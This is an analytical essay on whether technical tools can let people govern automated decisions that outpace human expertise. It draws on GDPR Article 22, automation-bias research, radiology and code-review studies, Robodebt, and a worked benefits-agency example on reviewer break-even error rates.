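# Whether technical tools can let humans govern automated decisions when AI outpaces human expertise

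## What it means to govern automated decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a claimant keeps a benefit or whether a car brakes. Some of these systems learn from data, while others apply rules written by a programmer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

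Automated systems increasingly make decisions faster than people can follow, in greater numbers than people can review, or on questions that few people could answer. Two claims about governing these decisions need separate examination. The necessity claim is that people cannot govern them without technical support, meaning software, mathematical methods or AI systems that help people set standards, check decisions or intervene. The sufficiency claim is that people can govern them with that support. Someone who accepts the necessity claim but rejects the sufficiency claim has a good reason to automate less.

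Loose definitions of "automated" and "govern" can make the problem seem not to exist. If a signature is enough to make a decision human, hardly any public authority automates decisions, and if putting someone in front of a screen counts as governing, people already govern almost every system.

### The person who approves everything

When a system refuses a loan and sends the letter without anyone at the bank looking, clearly no human is governing the decision. It is harder to tell whether a human is governing when an official looks at every recommendation and approves every one.

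The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, determines whether a decision legally counts as automated. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome.

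The scope of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. Taken literally, that would let a bank avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out that European guidance from 2018 requires "meaningful" oversight before a company's decisions fall outside Article 22, and they try to define what that could mean.

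They model the human as something the program can call on partway through, much as theorists of computation let a machine consult an "oracle". A call is a real query only if the person's answer can change which results remain possible. The power to halt the program does not count. They call a set-up with no real queries trivial monitoring. If there is exactly one real query and its answer becomes the output, they call it an endpoint action, and if there is more than one, an involved interaction. A route planner, for example, can show a driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring), offer several to choose from (endpoint action), or work out the journey with the driver from the departure time onwards (involved interaction). On their reading, Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring where the stakes are high enough, and current legal thinking accepts an endpoint action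 as meaningful.

The scheme specifies exactly what a person is able to do, but not what she actually does. In Chiodo and colleagues' own example, the users of automated credit scores from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had a real but weak choice at the end of the process, yet the courts treated the arrangement as though they had only been monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues attribute the users' slide into monitoring to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves.

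Working conditions and management, as well as psychology, can keep people from overriding an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

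The EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It does not class all recommendation systems as automated decision-making, but it advises organisations to presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the recommendations.

It seems better to define a decision as automated if a computer system makes it, or if the person who signs it off adds nothing. A reviewer can agree with every recommendation and still add something. If she receives a hundred correct recommendations, she should approve them all, and her record will look exactly like that of a colleague who approved them without opening the files. The two reviewers differ in what they would do with a wrong recommendation, which an approval rate can't show.

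The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments, and *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the campaign network EDRi, objects that they would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states also wanted to keep the prohibition. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise text that preserves it but adds that a company relying on the contract exception need not show that only a fully automated process could have made the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members agree a position, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*,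 so the 2016 text of Article 22 still applies in the EU. The United Kingdom has already replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Much of the debate uses terms from discussions of military drones. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, algorithms select people to audit only when an official asks. With a human on the loop, the system sorts through data continuously and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to act on them. With humans out of the loop, the machines handle everything.

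These labels describe where a person stands in a process, which doesn't guarantee that the person can control the decision. The Polish advisers, for example, were in the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Danaher himself warns that people in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system too complex for humans to understand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This creates an illusion of control and means those people can be blamed when harm occurs.

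### Governing, and the part of it called oversight

Governing automated decisions means setting the standard they must meet, determining whether they meet it, and changing, stopping or undoing them when they do not.

Setting the standard requires writing down the rules of entitlement and deciding how many errors are tolerable and whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment. Checking whether decisions meet the standard requires some access to ground truth, the correct answer to a case, established independently of the system being checked. The power to act must cover past decisions as well as future ones, because correcting the program does not help the people it has already turned down.

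People who understand an automated decision cannot govern it unless they also have the power to change it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

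Oversight is the part of governing that people do while a system is in use: they watch its decisions and step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight, when an operator can still intervene before a decision takes effect, while Gaube and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer might notice performance drifting over many cases and retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Their definition allows for technological support but doesn't require it, which leaves open whether such support is necessary.

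"Oversight" should mean something narrower than "governing" because attentive overseers can serve a bad standard. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had reported and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. Their managers set targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees let notices through without proper review. Giving employees better screens or more training would not have changed those targets.

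### Speed, volume and difficulty

AI outpaces people when its decisions are too fast, too numerous or too difficult for them to follow. These gaps are worth separating because a remedy for one may be useless against another, but writers often group them under a phrase like "human limitations".

Some automated decisions happen too fast for people to intervene. Securities trading programs, for example, can place and withdraw orders in fractions of a second, so a supervisor learns what a program did only afterward. The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, shows the same problem. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the official investigation, the self-driving system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the human driver only 0.2 seconds before,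 which is roughly human reaction time and too late for anyone to act on the warning. An alert driver might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, but this driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. When decisions are this fast, it helps to delay their effect or set limits in advance.

The trouble with benefit claims is that there are more of them than caseworkers can get through. A trained caseworker can decide an ordinary claim, given the file and enough time, and the EDPS accepts that the Robodebt staff had the understanding to override the system's outputs. Checking a sample of claims would help, and so would hiring more caseworkers, though that costs money.

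Difficulty is a separate problem. If a system produces a mathematical proof, or a diagnosis from a scan, that no available reviewer could have produced, giving the reviewer another month or hiring more people with the same expertise may not help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this predicament in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS quotes. An organisation installs a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working.

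Difficulty in this sense depends on the question, not the system. When a case is one that any caseworker could work out herself, she can check a program's answer even if the program is entirely opaque. A reviewer who understands each step of a long calculation may still have no idea whether it was the right calculation to do.

### The argument in six premises

People who hold that technical tools are both necessary and sufficient for governing automated decisions rarely set out the whole argument. It can be put as follows:

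1. Governing decisions requires being able to tell whether they meet the standard.
2. Reviewers without technical help cannot tell this once automated decisions outpace them.
3. Institutions without new tools cannot make up the shortfall.
4. Technical tools can make it up.
5. People can trust those tools without having the expertise that is lacking.
6. People who act through those tools are still governing.

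Premises 1 to 3 make the necessity claim and premises 4 to 6 the sufficiency claim.

Premise 1 has two readings. "Tell whether decisions meet the standard" can mean knowing whether each decision is right, or knowing how the decisions turn out overall, which is closer to what Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer provides. The first reading is more demanding, so it makes it easier to show that unaided people fall short but harder to show that tools would be enough. An argument that used the first reading for the necessity claim and the second for the sufficiency claim would rest on an equivocation.

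Premise 3 is included because people seldom govern anything alone. Hospital boards supervise surgeons whose operations they could not perform by relying on qualifications, second opinions, complaints and lawsuits. If such arrangements could be extended to machines, the necessity claim would fail even if every individual reviewer lacked the expertise to judge the machines' decisions.

On the sufficiency side, premise 5 risks a regress. A tool that checks whether a proof is sound is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the tool itself is sound, and if she needs a mathematician to tell her, she could have asked the mathematician about the proof. Premise 6 raises a different doubt, because one could accept that the tools work and still think that people who act on their results have handed over the decision. That bears on legitimacy, the property that gives public decisions their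 rightful authority.

Technical tools could be sufficient in some areas and not in others. They might help people oversee more decisions than they could review unaided, but not decisions that are too difficult for them to judge. In that case, tools would be sufficient for governing decisions on benefit claims but not for research mathematics.

### An invented benefits agency

Some of these questions depend on quantities, and a hypothetical agency makes them easier to work through. Its numbers are invented and round.

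The agency's system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year on benefit claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are wrong. The agency's 50 reviewers each check 20 cases a day, 220 days a year, for a total of 220,000 cases.

The least realistic part of the example is the known 1% error rate. A real agency would have to estimate its error rate by establishing the correct outcome of at least some claims without relying on the system. It would then know roughly how many claimants it had wronged or overpaid, but not who most of them were.

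## What human reviewers can do without technical help

Premise 2 holds that reviewers without technical help cannot tell whether automated decisions meet the standard once AI outpaces their expertise. Many governments have written the opposite assumption into law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents, from statutes to software manuals, that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

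All of these policies need a reviewer who can recognise a bad output. Green interprets the research as showing that people mostly can't. They dismiss accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones, so when they override an algorithm, they usually make the decision worse. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly override algorithms, often to detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommended releasing.

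The judges are a less clear case than the police officers. A facial recognition match is either right or wrong, but a judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may be weighing something the algorithm leaves out. Green also reports that judges often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend on those grounds.

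### An experiment on pretrial release

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly in an experiment than in a courtroom. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial. Some also saw an estimate from a risk assessment program trained on historical data from the US Department of Justice. The payment scheme rewarded participants for giving their true predictions. Afterwards, they said how well they thought they and the program had done.

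Participants who saw the program's estimates still predicted less accurately than the program did alone. They could have matched it by copying its estimates, so their adjustments made the predictions worse on balance. They could not judge the program's accuracy or their own. Green and Chen also found that the defendant's race affected how participants used the program. With its help, they gave higher risk predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants. This is a problem for any policy that relies on people to correct an algorithm's bias.

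These participants were crowd workers rather than judges, with no experience of the courts and no lawyers to listen to, and better conditions might have helped them. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports later experiments in which some changes to the set-up improved performance. But under every condition, participants failed to rely on the program more when it was performing well and less when it wasn't.

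Officials must also balance reducing risk against other goals, so a more accurate prediction doesn't always produce a better decision, as Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Participants in their experiments on pretrial release and lending became more averse to risk when they saw risk scores, according to NeurIPS's summary of the talk *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. If real officials react the same way, a score can change the standard they apply as well as the information they have.

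### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers, yielding 370 comparisons between a human-AI combination and each partner alone. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

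The average combines two opposite results. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who made the final decision with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the combination 90%.

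Vaccaro and colleagues' suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Organisations usually automate a task because the system does it at least as well as their staff. If the explanation is right, those are the conditions under which staff are worst at correcting the system.

Newer evidence suggests that combinations of humans and AI still do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, which gave some reason to think the problem might be fading. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drew on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short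 of the better partner (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans audited only 30 papers at each stage.

A more serious objection is that these experiments gave most participants little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the original 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the others they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure differs clearly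 from zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

Experiments may well underrate experienced staff, but experience teaches a reviewer to recognise errors only if she finds out which decisions were errors. At a benefits agency, someone whose claim is wrongly refused may appeal, but someone who is overpaid has little reason to complain. A reviewer could therefore approve overpayments for years without learning of most of them.

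### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads reviewers to make two kinds of mistake: commission errors, in which they follow bad advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which they do nothing because the system raised no alarm. Green says experts are susceptible too. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives an example of people believing an AI's answers too readily. In one study, even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms.

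Reviewers can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with nearly 55,000 women, radiologists tended to agree too often with the software's mistaken flags and too seldom with its correct ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. In an experiment described in an interview from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, an AI that was more accurate than most radiologists didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their assessments moved towards its own. They did better with the AI when it was confident, but worse than with no AI when it was uncertain. Telling reviewers to trust the AI less would therefore fix some of their mistakes and cause others.

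Errors are also hard to notice when they are rare. Each reviewer at the invented benefits agency checks 20 cases a day, of which 1% are wrong, so she sees one error every five working days on average. It's difficult to read the hundredth file as carefully as the first when the previous 99 needed no correction. Radiologists who check a good AI also have to find occasional mistakes among mostly correct answers. One told Smithsonian Magazine, in *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*, that this "requires a whole mental rewiring".

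Reviewers who are becoming less vigilant can look as if they are gaining confidence in a good tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open. Even after years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them.

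Reviewers may also lose the skill that made them worth consulting. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the remaining part harder and cause the operator's skills to deteriorate. A caseworker who used to decide claims from scratch got practice with every file. If she now only approves recommendations, she gets less practice but still has to recognise the claims the system has misread.

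*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines whether doctors lost skill at four medical centres in Poland that had started using AI to point out growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

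That is a large drop within a few months. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop AI caused.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

The experiments above gave people time to consider each case. Code review at software companies is an example of what can happen when the number of cases grows. Programmers propose changes to a program in pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes take effect. Checking these changes raises the same problem of volume as checking decisions about people.

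*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

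The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review, meaning that a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

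Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny because a machine wrote it. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They found that changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. This points to a shortage of time more than to misplaced trust. The company partly chose to accept that shortage, because late in the period it began allowing some changes through with only automated review.

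It is less clear that quality suffered. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusual in having unlimited AI budgets and a public target.

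Evidence on how often people review AI-assisted changes to open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points below the rate for other changes, which held steady at roughly 80%. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

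### What unaided review does to the benefits agency

The invented agency's 50 reviewers can check 220,000 of its 1,000,000 decisions. If they choose cases at random, they will see 2,200 wrong decisions and 217,800 correct ones. If they catch 60% of those errors, they will fix 1,320.

Reviewers can also make things worse through wrong overrides, which are reversals of correct decisions. If they override 5% of the correct decisions they see, they create 10,890 new errors, and the agency would finish the year with 19,570 wrong decisions instead of the 10,000 it would have had without reviewers.

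An error rate of 5% doesn't sound reckless, since it amounts to about one mistake a day for each reviewer. It does so much damage because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. To find the rate at which review stops helping, set the new errors equal to the errors fixed:

217,800 × w = 1,320, so w ≈ 0.6%

Here w is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly override. To break even, a reviewer can reverse only about one correct decision in 165, or one every eight working days. More generally, if the system's error rate is e and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the break-even rate is

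w = c × e / (1 − e)

Even reviewers who caught every error would do more harm than good if they wrongly overrode more than about 1% of correct decisions. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the break-even rate would be 6.7%, and the harmful reviewers described above would do some good. A reviewer therefore has to be more accurate to improve on a better system.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may reasonably disagree. If leaving someone without money for rent is ten times as bad as paying a claim in error, and reviewers may only turn refusals into payments, each correct reversal makes up for ten wrong ones. The break-even rate for the refusals they check then rises tenfold. Whether human review is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how the agency weighs the two kinds of error, which it has to decide before it can judge its reviewers.

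Hiring more reviewers helps only if they are accurate enough. Each reviewer checks 4,400 cases a year, so the agency would need 228 reviewers to check every decision. At the same rates, they would fix 6,000 errors and create 49,500. If they wrongly overrode only 0.3% of correct decisions, they would still fix 6,000 errors but create 2,970. Fifty reviewers who made no mistakes would still leave 7,800 errors in the cases they didn't check.

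The agency also could not learn the system's error rate by counting overrides. Its 50 reviewers would reverse 12,210 decisions, 5.6% of those they checked, although the system was wrong in only 1% of cases. Nearly nine out of ten reversals would be mistakes. The agency could get a better estimate by having experienced staff establish the right answer for a small random sample. If they investigated 2,000 claims and found 20 errors, the agency could estimate the error rate at about 1%, give or take half a percentage point.

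### Radiologists who were right to disagree

Some reviewers are well within the break-even rate. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, studied 32,501 scans that an AI had checked for pulmonary embolism and a radiologist had diagnosed. The AI and the radiologist agreed on 97.8%. Expert chest radiologists then examined the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases, according to the trade magazine RT. About 15% of the confirmed embolisms (483 cases) were found only because a radiologist was involved.

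In the terms of the benefits agency example, the radiologists overrode the AI on roughly 700 scans, rightly about 630 times and wrongly about 80. If the AI was correct whenever the radiologists agreed with it, they wrongly overrode about 0.25% of its correct answers. Because they fixed about 630 errors, they could have wrongly overridden nearly 2% of its correct answers before doing more harm than good.

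Carey's earlier report on the same scans, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, gives less impressive figures from a 2024 conference. In it, the radiologists were right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77%, so they still fixed more than three errors for each one they introduced.

The experts reviewed only cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, so nobody would have noticed a clot that both missed. The radiologist might have missed such a clot because the AI had raised no alarm. The radiologists had also seen the AI's output before making their diagnoses, so we can't tell from the study how they would have done without it.

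Even with these caveats, it shows that people can oversee a fairly accurate system without making it worse. A radiologist can read the whole scan and diagnose an embolism without the AI, much as people could classify the birds in the experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. A heavier load doesn't always make oversight worse. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the monthly number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis held steady and the patient death rate stayed roughly the same. But ten scans a month is far fewer than the agency's 20 cases a day.

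Reviewers can also have information that a system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a program that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff overrode many of the program's errors. At the benefits agency, the system might stop a payment because a claimant missed an interview. A caseworker who phones her might learn that she was in hospital, which no analysis of the agency's records would reveal if nobody had recorded it.

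Context helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to find it. A reviewer who handles 20 cases in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. If she reads only the file the system has already processed, she can offer little more than a second opinion on the same facts. The discretion that lets her make an exception for the claimant in hospital also lets her treat similar claimants differently for bad reasons, as the American judges seem to have done.

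### Where premise 2 holds

Premise 2 needs some care when applied to speed. A reviewer cannot stop a decision that takes effect before she has time to react, as the Uber crash showed, and neither training nor extra staff would change that. She may still be able to examine the records afterwards and determine whether the decision met the standard. Losing the chance to intervene in time matters most when the harm is irreversible.

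When the problem is volume, the premise holds if governing requires knowing whether each decision is right. The agency's reviewers never see 78% of its decisions, and the software company's reviewers kept up partly by approving changes without comment. The obstacle is largely money, since an organisation with enough accurate reviewers could check everything. If governing requires knowing only how decisions turn out overall, the premise fails for ordinary benefit claims, because a carefully checked sample gives the agency its error rate without any new technology.

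The premise is strongest when decisions are too difficult for reviewers. In the experiments, people tended to make a system's answers worse when it was better than they were at the task, and most of those were tasks people could at least attempt. When a question is beyond everyone available, checking a sample doesn't help, because nobody can tell which sampled answers are wrong. The exceptions are questions whose answers become known later. A reviewer who can't judge a forecast or a difficult diagnosis today may be able to compare it with what happens, provided that the agency or the patient can wait.

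## Whether institutions can supervise experts they do not understand

An institution may have other ways to control an automated system even if none of its reviewers can recognise the system's errors. Legislatures set up agencies to regulate medicines and nuclear plants because legislators lack the expertise to do it themselves, and judges who could not design a reactor hear disputes about reactor licences. If such arrangements also work for automated decisions, premise 3 is false, and people can govern those decisions without new technical tools.

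### Lessons from administrative law

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) develops this comparison from American administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. The paper is about AI systems that help govern AI, for instance by setting the level of risk that triggers a full safety evaluation, but it starts from a general problem. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may drift away from its original purpose. The legislature and courts lose the benefit of the agency's expertise if they interfere constantly, but they lose control of the agency if they never interfere.

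One solution is to limit what the agency may decide. Congress must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it hands over a major question. At the hypothetical benefits agency, legislators would decide who is entitled to what and how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, and the system would only apply their decisions. Caputo suggests some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may be too important to hand over without close human direction.

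Courts check how an agency reached its decision. Under the Supreme Court's Chenery ruling of 1947, an agency has to stand by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the decision later with new ones. In "hard look" review, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, even if they can't tell whether the choice was correct. In the State Farm case of 1983, an agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Court sent the decision back, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the judges could see without engineering expertise.

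Before adopting a rule, an agency must usually also publish a draft and consider the public's comments on it. Caputo thinks this makes the rules more legitimate and also better, because the people a rule affects know things that the agency doesn't.

A small Dutch study gives some support for this. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from a city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map how a program for assessing welfare claims fitted into the city's procedures. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't reveal, including claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions. Publishing a register may achieve little if nobody can use it. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform.

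Checking procedures catches some errors better than others. A judge can see that an agency ignored an alternative or contradicted its own evidence, but may find no fault in the procedure if the agency considered everything and still got the answer wrong. American lawyers still disagree about how far to trust agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes because, as Caputo puts it, deference left agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that much of administrative law doesn't fit AI.

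### Approval before use, and the option of not automating

Courts usually get involved only after someone has complained. Green, who doubts that individual reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors, wants institutions to act before a government agency uses one. Under his proposal, the agency would first publish a report justifying the algorithm and giving evidence that staff can oversee it as planned. The public or a democratically accountable body would then decide whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must report on how they intend to use it, and the City Council discusses the report in public before voting.

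The agency's report would first have to show that the use is acceptable, because Green would ban some uses however accurate the algorithm is. It would then have to assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can mostly automate it. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the cases between, they should use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them. Developers would test this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards. None of the 41 policies Green surveyed required such experiments before a system went into use.

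This proposal has institutions decide while they still have a real choice. A council that can't follow an algorithm's calculations can still understand that the algorithm refused 300 valid claims in a trial, or that caseworkers did worse with it than without it. But democratic approval doesn't rule out a harsh or careless policy, since a council may want the savings as much as the agency does.

The option of not automating is easy to overlook. Green points out that an agency that refuses an algorithm can still improve its service in other ways. This can be expensive, though. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency needs an hour to decide a claim from scratch. At 8 claims a day, or 1,760 a year, the agency would need about 570 caseworkers for a million claims. If they got 3% of claims wrong, they would make 30,000 wrong decisions a year, compared with the system's 10,000. In return, claimants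 would deal with someone who could listen to them, and a second caseworker could understand the first one's mistakes.

Strictly speaking, an agency that keeps its caseworkers hasn't refuted the necessity claim. It has no automated decisions to govern, and has shown only that it can manage without them. That is a realistic choice for benefit claims, which people decided for decades. For tasks people can't do at all, such as high-speed trading, refusing to automate means giving them up.

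### Making someone answer for the harm

Holding a firm liable requires less technical understanding from courts and regulators. A court that can't follow a trading algorithm can still see that the algorithm lost a client's money and order the firm to pay, which gives the firm a reason to find out how the algorithm works. An article in the National Law Review recommends borrowing from financial regulation, which requires broker-dealers to name the individuals who supervise their automated systems. When an algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. The regulator doesn't need to understand every technical detail, but the named supervisor must understand the system well enough to know when to pause it. The rule makes the firm responsible for fixing any lack of expertise but doesn't specify how.

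Organisations can also arrange for the wrong person to take the blame. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that human oversight is partly a tool for managers to distribute liability. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigating officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the companies responsible because they had chosen to use it.

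Liability also depends on someone coming forward, and a claimant whom the benefits agency wrongly refuses may not realise that it made a mistake.

### Robodebt

Robodebt casts doubt on whether institutions can be trusted to supervise automated decisions, because so many of them had a chance to stop it. The Australian scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). It calculated a person's average fortnightly income from annual tax records and treated that average as what the person had earned in each fortnight.

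Understanding the flaw in this method took no expertise. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which he had truthfully reported no income. Government departments already held data showing that many claimants didn't have steady incomes.

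Many people knew that something was wrong with Australia's Robodebt scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), from the Australian financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some officials knew that the scheme had no proper legal basis. In the preface to her report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to stop this from coming to light. The government still continued the scheme until November 2019.

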